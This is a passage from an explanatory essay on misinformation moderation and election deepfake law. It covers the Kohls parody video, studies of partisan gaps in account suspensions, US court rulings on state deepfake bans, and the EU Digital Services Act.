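In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted an AI-narrated parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, in which an imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was one. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, then shared Musk's post. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit cited evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting US senator thought the video was realistic.

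A detector that examined only the file would have to treat both posts alike, even though Kohls's was plainly a joke and Musk's could deceive people. A platform can distinguish them by judging each post together with its caption, but that is harder to automate. Removing every copy would also take down Kohls's post because of what Musk omitted from his.

Opinions raise a different problem, because no value of p applies to them. Disputed scientific claims do have a p, but it can change quickly. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. Nobody had shown that the claim was true, and the origin is still in dispute. But removal at a 90% threshold requires near-certainty that a claim is false, and Facebook no longer had that certainty and may never have had it.

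Later evidence sometimes supports material that a platform restricted. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Twitter cited its rule against hacked material, then changed the rule within two days. Facebook limited the story's reach while it waited for fact-checkers. In 2022 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported that they had authenticated some of the emails. Their reporting showed that Twitter had briefly stopped voters from sharing genuine documents three weeks before an election, though it did not prove the accusations that the *New York Post* had based on them.

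### Why Twitter suspended more conservatives

Many conservatives see the laptop story as proof that platforms apply their rules to only one side. Because a single case cannot show a pattern, researchers have compared large numbers of accounts.

*Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had posted #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

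The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites in the month before the election. To answer the objection that fact-checkers lean left, the researchers had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the same 60 sites, and the result was similar. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* adds that the result also held when only Republicans rated the sites.

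A rule that ignored politics could have produced this gap. Suppose, using invented rates, that Twitter suspended 40% of accounts that often shared low-quality links and 2% of all others. If 45% of the Trump group and 7% of the Biden group were frequent sharers, it would have suspended about 19% of the first group and 5% of the second. The researchers accept that a biased rule could have led to the same totals, and conclude only that unequal suspensions are not by themselves evidence of bias.

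A larger gap in the study, which Reason also points out, is that nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended these accounts. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, after which Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, so some of the suspensions may have had little to do with sharing links to unreliable news. The users were also unusually political, and the period was unusual because one side was disputing an election it had lost.

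*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used 218,382 English-language Community Notes proposed on X between January 2023 and June 2024, instead of relying on fact-checkers or ratings of whole websites.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Share of those notes that raters approved | 10.4% | 6.8% |
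| Share of all approved notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts attracted 1.5 times as many proposed notes, and each note was 1.5 times as likely to be approved. Together, these differences produce the study's headline ratio of 2.3. The ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers inferred users' politics with only one of their methods.

The gap widened after bridging, which is good evidence that hostile raters don't explain it. If left-leaning contributors had simply written more notes against their opponents, bridging should have filtered out many of the extra notes and narrowed the gap.

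It is weaker evidence about how often each side misleads. Renault and colleagues used a random sample of posts containing the word "the" to check whether Republicans simply posted more, and found that Democrats did. But such a sample includes posts about football and recipes, so it cannot show which side posts more about the contested subjects where misinformation is common. The data also omit misleading posts that nobody proposed a note for.

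Even a neutral rule can discourage one side more than the other. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform that removes only toxic posts, such as insults. Civil posts then reach more people. Most of the extra readers are friendly to writers in the political majority, but writers in the minority meet more hostility and may stop posting. The model is theoretical and does not deal with misinformation, but it shows why counting suspensions could miss some of the speech that moderation suppresses.

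None of these studies rules out bias in individual decisions. To test for it directly, reviewers could reapply the written rule to posts that a platform had restricted and similar ones it had left up, without seeing the authors' names or politics. Outsiders would need the company's records to do this.

### Platforms' rights and government pressure in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains governments, not private companies. X can therefore remove or demote lawful speech without violating it.

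In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws against platforms removing or demoting certain posts, which supporters saw as protection for conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper does, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a political balance it prefers. The majority left open whether the same protection extends to feeds that respond only to how users behave, which matters for any platform that ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement.

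The same protection makes it hard to force platforms to act against misinformation. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated political falsehoods, and that laws requiring platforms to remove posts, explain their decisions or redesign their feeds are likely to fail. Mei considers this a serious flaw because a rule meant to serve democratic debate could block nearly every attempt to protect it. Defenders of the doctrine would answer that a government able to order the removal of lies could also decide what counts as a lie.

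Officials can also pressure platforms without passing a law. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users argued that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected their case by six votes to three because they had not shown that officials caused the restrictions or were likely to cause new ones. The court did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

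On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order promising to end federal censorship. Mei argues that his administration then did the opposite, for example by barring the Associated Press from press events over its choice of geographical names. Pressure on platforms has also continued. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $25 million, X about $10 million and YouTube about $24.5 million to settle lawsuits Trump had brought over the suspension of his accounts in 2021. The settlements create no legal precedent, but they give the companies a reason to hesitate over future moderation decisions.

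### State bans on election deepfakes

Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, count 31 states with election deepfake laws. Several of these laws have been challenged in court, beginning with two that California passed in 2024.

The first, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025, in a case that X had joined. According to the challengers, he based the ruling on Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post.

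The second law, AB 2839, targeted people who post deepfakes. It covered realistic fabricated media that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if this was likely to harm them. It also covered fake scenes of ballots or voting sites that could undermine confidence in a result, so posting the Eastmere picture of a man stuffing a drop box could have broken the law. Anyone who received such material could sue.

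Mendez struck this law down too, later in August 2025. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), reasons in several steps:

1. The law singled out speech by its subject. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing fakes that helped one, so a fabricated bribe was illegal but a fabricated rescue of a drowning child was not.
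2. A law of that kind must pass "strict scrutiny", which means that it must serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.
3. Protecting elections was a compelling interest. However, the state had less restrictive options, and it was too vague for the law to depend on harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects".
4. The law did not fit the established exceptions for defamation and fraud, because it required no actual injury.

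California had argued that satirists could add a label. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that the judge thought the law both censored and compelled speech. California appealed that September. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page that Kohls's lawyers keep updated, lists the case as open, with the challengers' brief filed in March 2026.

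Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes has survived so far, mainly because courts have not reached the constitutional question. The law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake in the period before an election without the consent of the person shown, if the sharer knows or should know that it is a deepfake and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks the law can lose the office they win.

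Kohls and Franson also challenged this law. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls could not sue because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue because her repost was unlabelled and arguably was a deepfake, but the court refused her an emergency order after she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for one. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), which has also been updated since 2024, reports that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X.

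X has had little success against Minnesota's deepfake law either. FindLaw reports that in December 2025 a judge found that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim. Her ruling did not address the company's free-speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its suit, and the state's attorney general has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

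Other judges have sided with the challengers. In January, one struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive" election media (The Washington Times, 2026). In September, another found that a milder Montana law, which only requires disclaimers on negative ads made with AI, is likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). That order protects only the former legislator and political committee who sued (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

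Powers Gardner and Cleland think legislatures should punish narrow kinds of election deception, whatever the technology, rather than write laws that depend on a definition of AI. If the definition is narrow, a liar can switch to another tool, and if it is broad, the law covers ordinary photo editing. Their approach would avoid this problem, but laws against false statements also face constitutional challenges. In August 2026, a conservative group won an exemption from a separate Minnesota law on election misinformation in the Eighth Circuit's *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) stresses that the exemption applies to nobody else.

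### The Digital Services Act and the charge of censorship

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms run their systems but does not make misinformation illegal. Whether a post is unlawful depends on national law and other EU law, and most false political claims are lawful. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

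The Code of Conduct on Disinformation lists steps platforms can take, such as cutting off advertising revenue and working with fact-checkers. Signing is voluntary, and X left an earlier version in 2023. But since July 2025, the Commission has treated the Code as a benchmark for whether a large platform is managing its risks properly. A company that stays out has to show that it meets its duties in another way.

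In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It objected to X's inadequate public archive of advertisements, its obstacles to researchers who wanted data, and its paid blue ticks, which suggested that X had verified an account's owner. It did not fine X for leaving any false post online, and it was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content and manipulation.

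American officials nevertheless called the fine an attack on free speech. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act.

The accusation doesn't fit the fine well, because blue ticks and an advertising archive have little to do with which opinions people may express. It applies better to the duty to reduce risks, because the possibility of being fined for doing too little raises the platform's C_miss in the threshold formula. If a wrongful removal costs the company 9 and a miss costs 1, it needs 90% confidence to remove a post. If possible fines raise the cost of a miss to 9, it needs only 50%, and it will remove many more lawful posts without any official asking it to.

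The Act also requires platforms to respect freedom of expression when they enforce their rules, and the Commission can also fine them for ignoring users' procedural rights. Whether this balances the pressure to restrict speech depends on which breaches the Commission pursues.

### Notice, appeal and outside review

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes, demotes or demonetizes a post must normally tell the author why. Platforms also submit these reasons to a public database. The author has at least six months to complain, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. An author who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding, or to a court. US federal law gives users no equivalent rights.

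Notice is the most important of these safeguards, because an author who does not know about a demotion cannot challenge it. Appeals correct only some of the mistakes, even with notice. Suppose a platform restricts the 45,000 true posts that the detector wrongly flagged. If 10% of the authors appeal and 80% of those succeed, it restores

45,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 3,600 posts

or 8% of them. Some will return too late to be useful, such as a correct warning about a closed polling station that reappears three days after the vote.

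Statistics on appeals are easy to misread, because a company that reverses few decisions may have made few mistakes, or its users may have given up on the process. Independent reviewers could measure errors better by rechecking a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed. A platform could then publish error rates for each rule and language, and for demotions separately from removals. Outside bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board can examine individual cases thoroughly, but they hear too few to estimate how often the company is wrong.

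### Whether adding context avoids the problem

Many critics of removal would prefer platforms to leave posts up and add context. A mistake then does less harm, because people can still read the post.

But when a mistake does less harm, weaker evidence is enough to justify acting, so platforms will make more mistakes. If 10% of posts were false and a company put a "false" label on every post the detector flagged, one label in three would be wrong, and 45,000 accurate posts would be labeled false. A note that gives its evidence does less damage than a label alone because readers can check it, but it takes longer to produce. And if the platform quietly demotes every post with a note, as Meta did with posts its fact-checkers rated false, the author loses the audience anyway.

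Context is also safest legally when the platform chooses to add it. In the United States, a label or note that a company writes is its own speech. When a state orders speakers to add a disclaimer, a court may treat the order as compelled speech, as happened with California's rule for satirists. Kohls had labelled his video voluntarily, and that label put it outside the scope of Minnesota's law.
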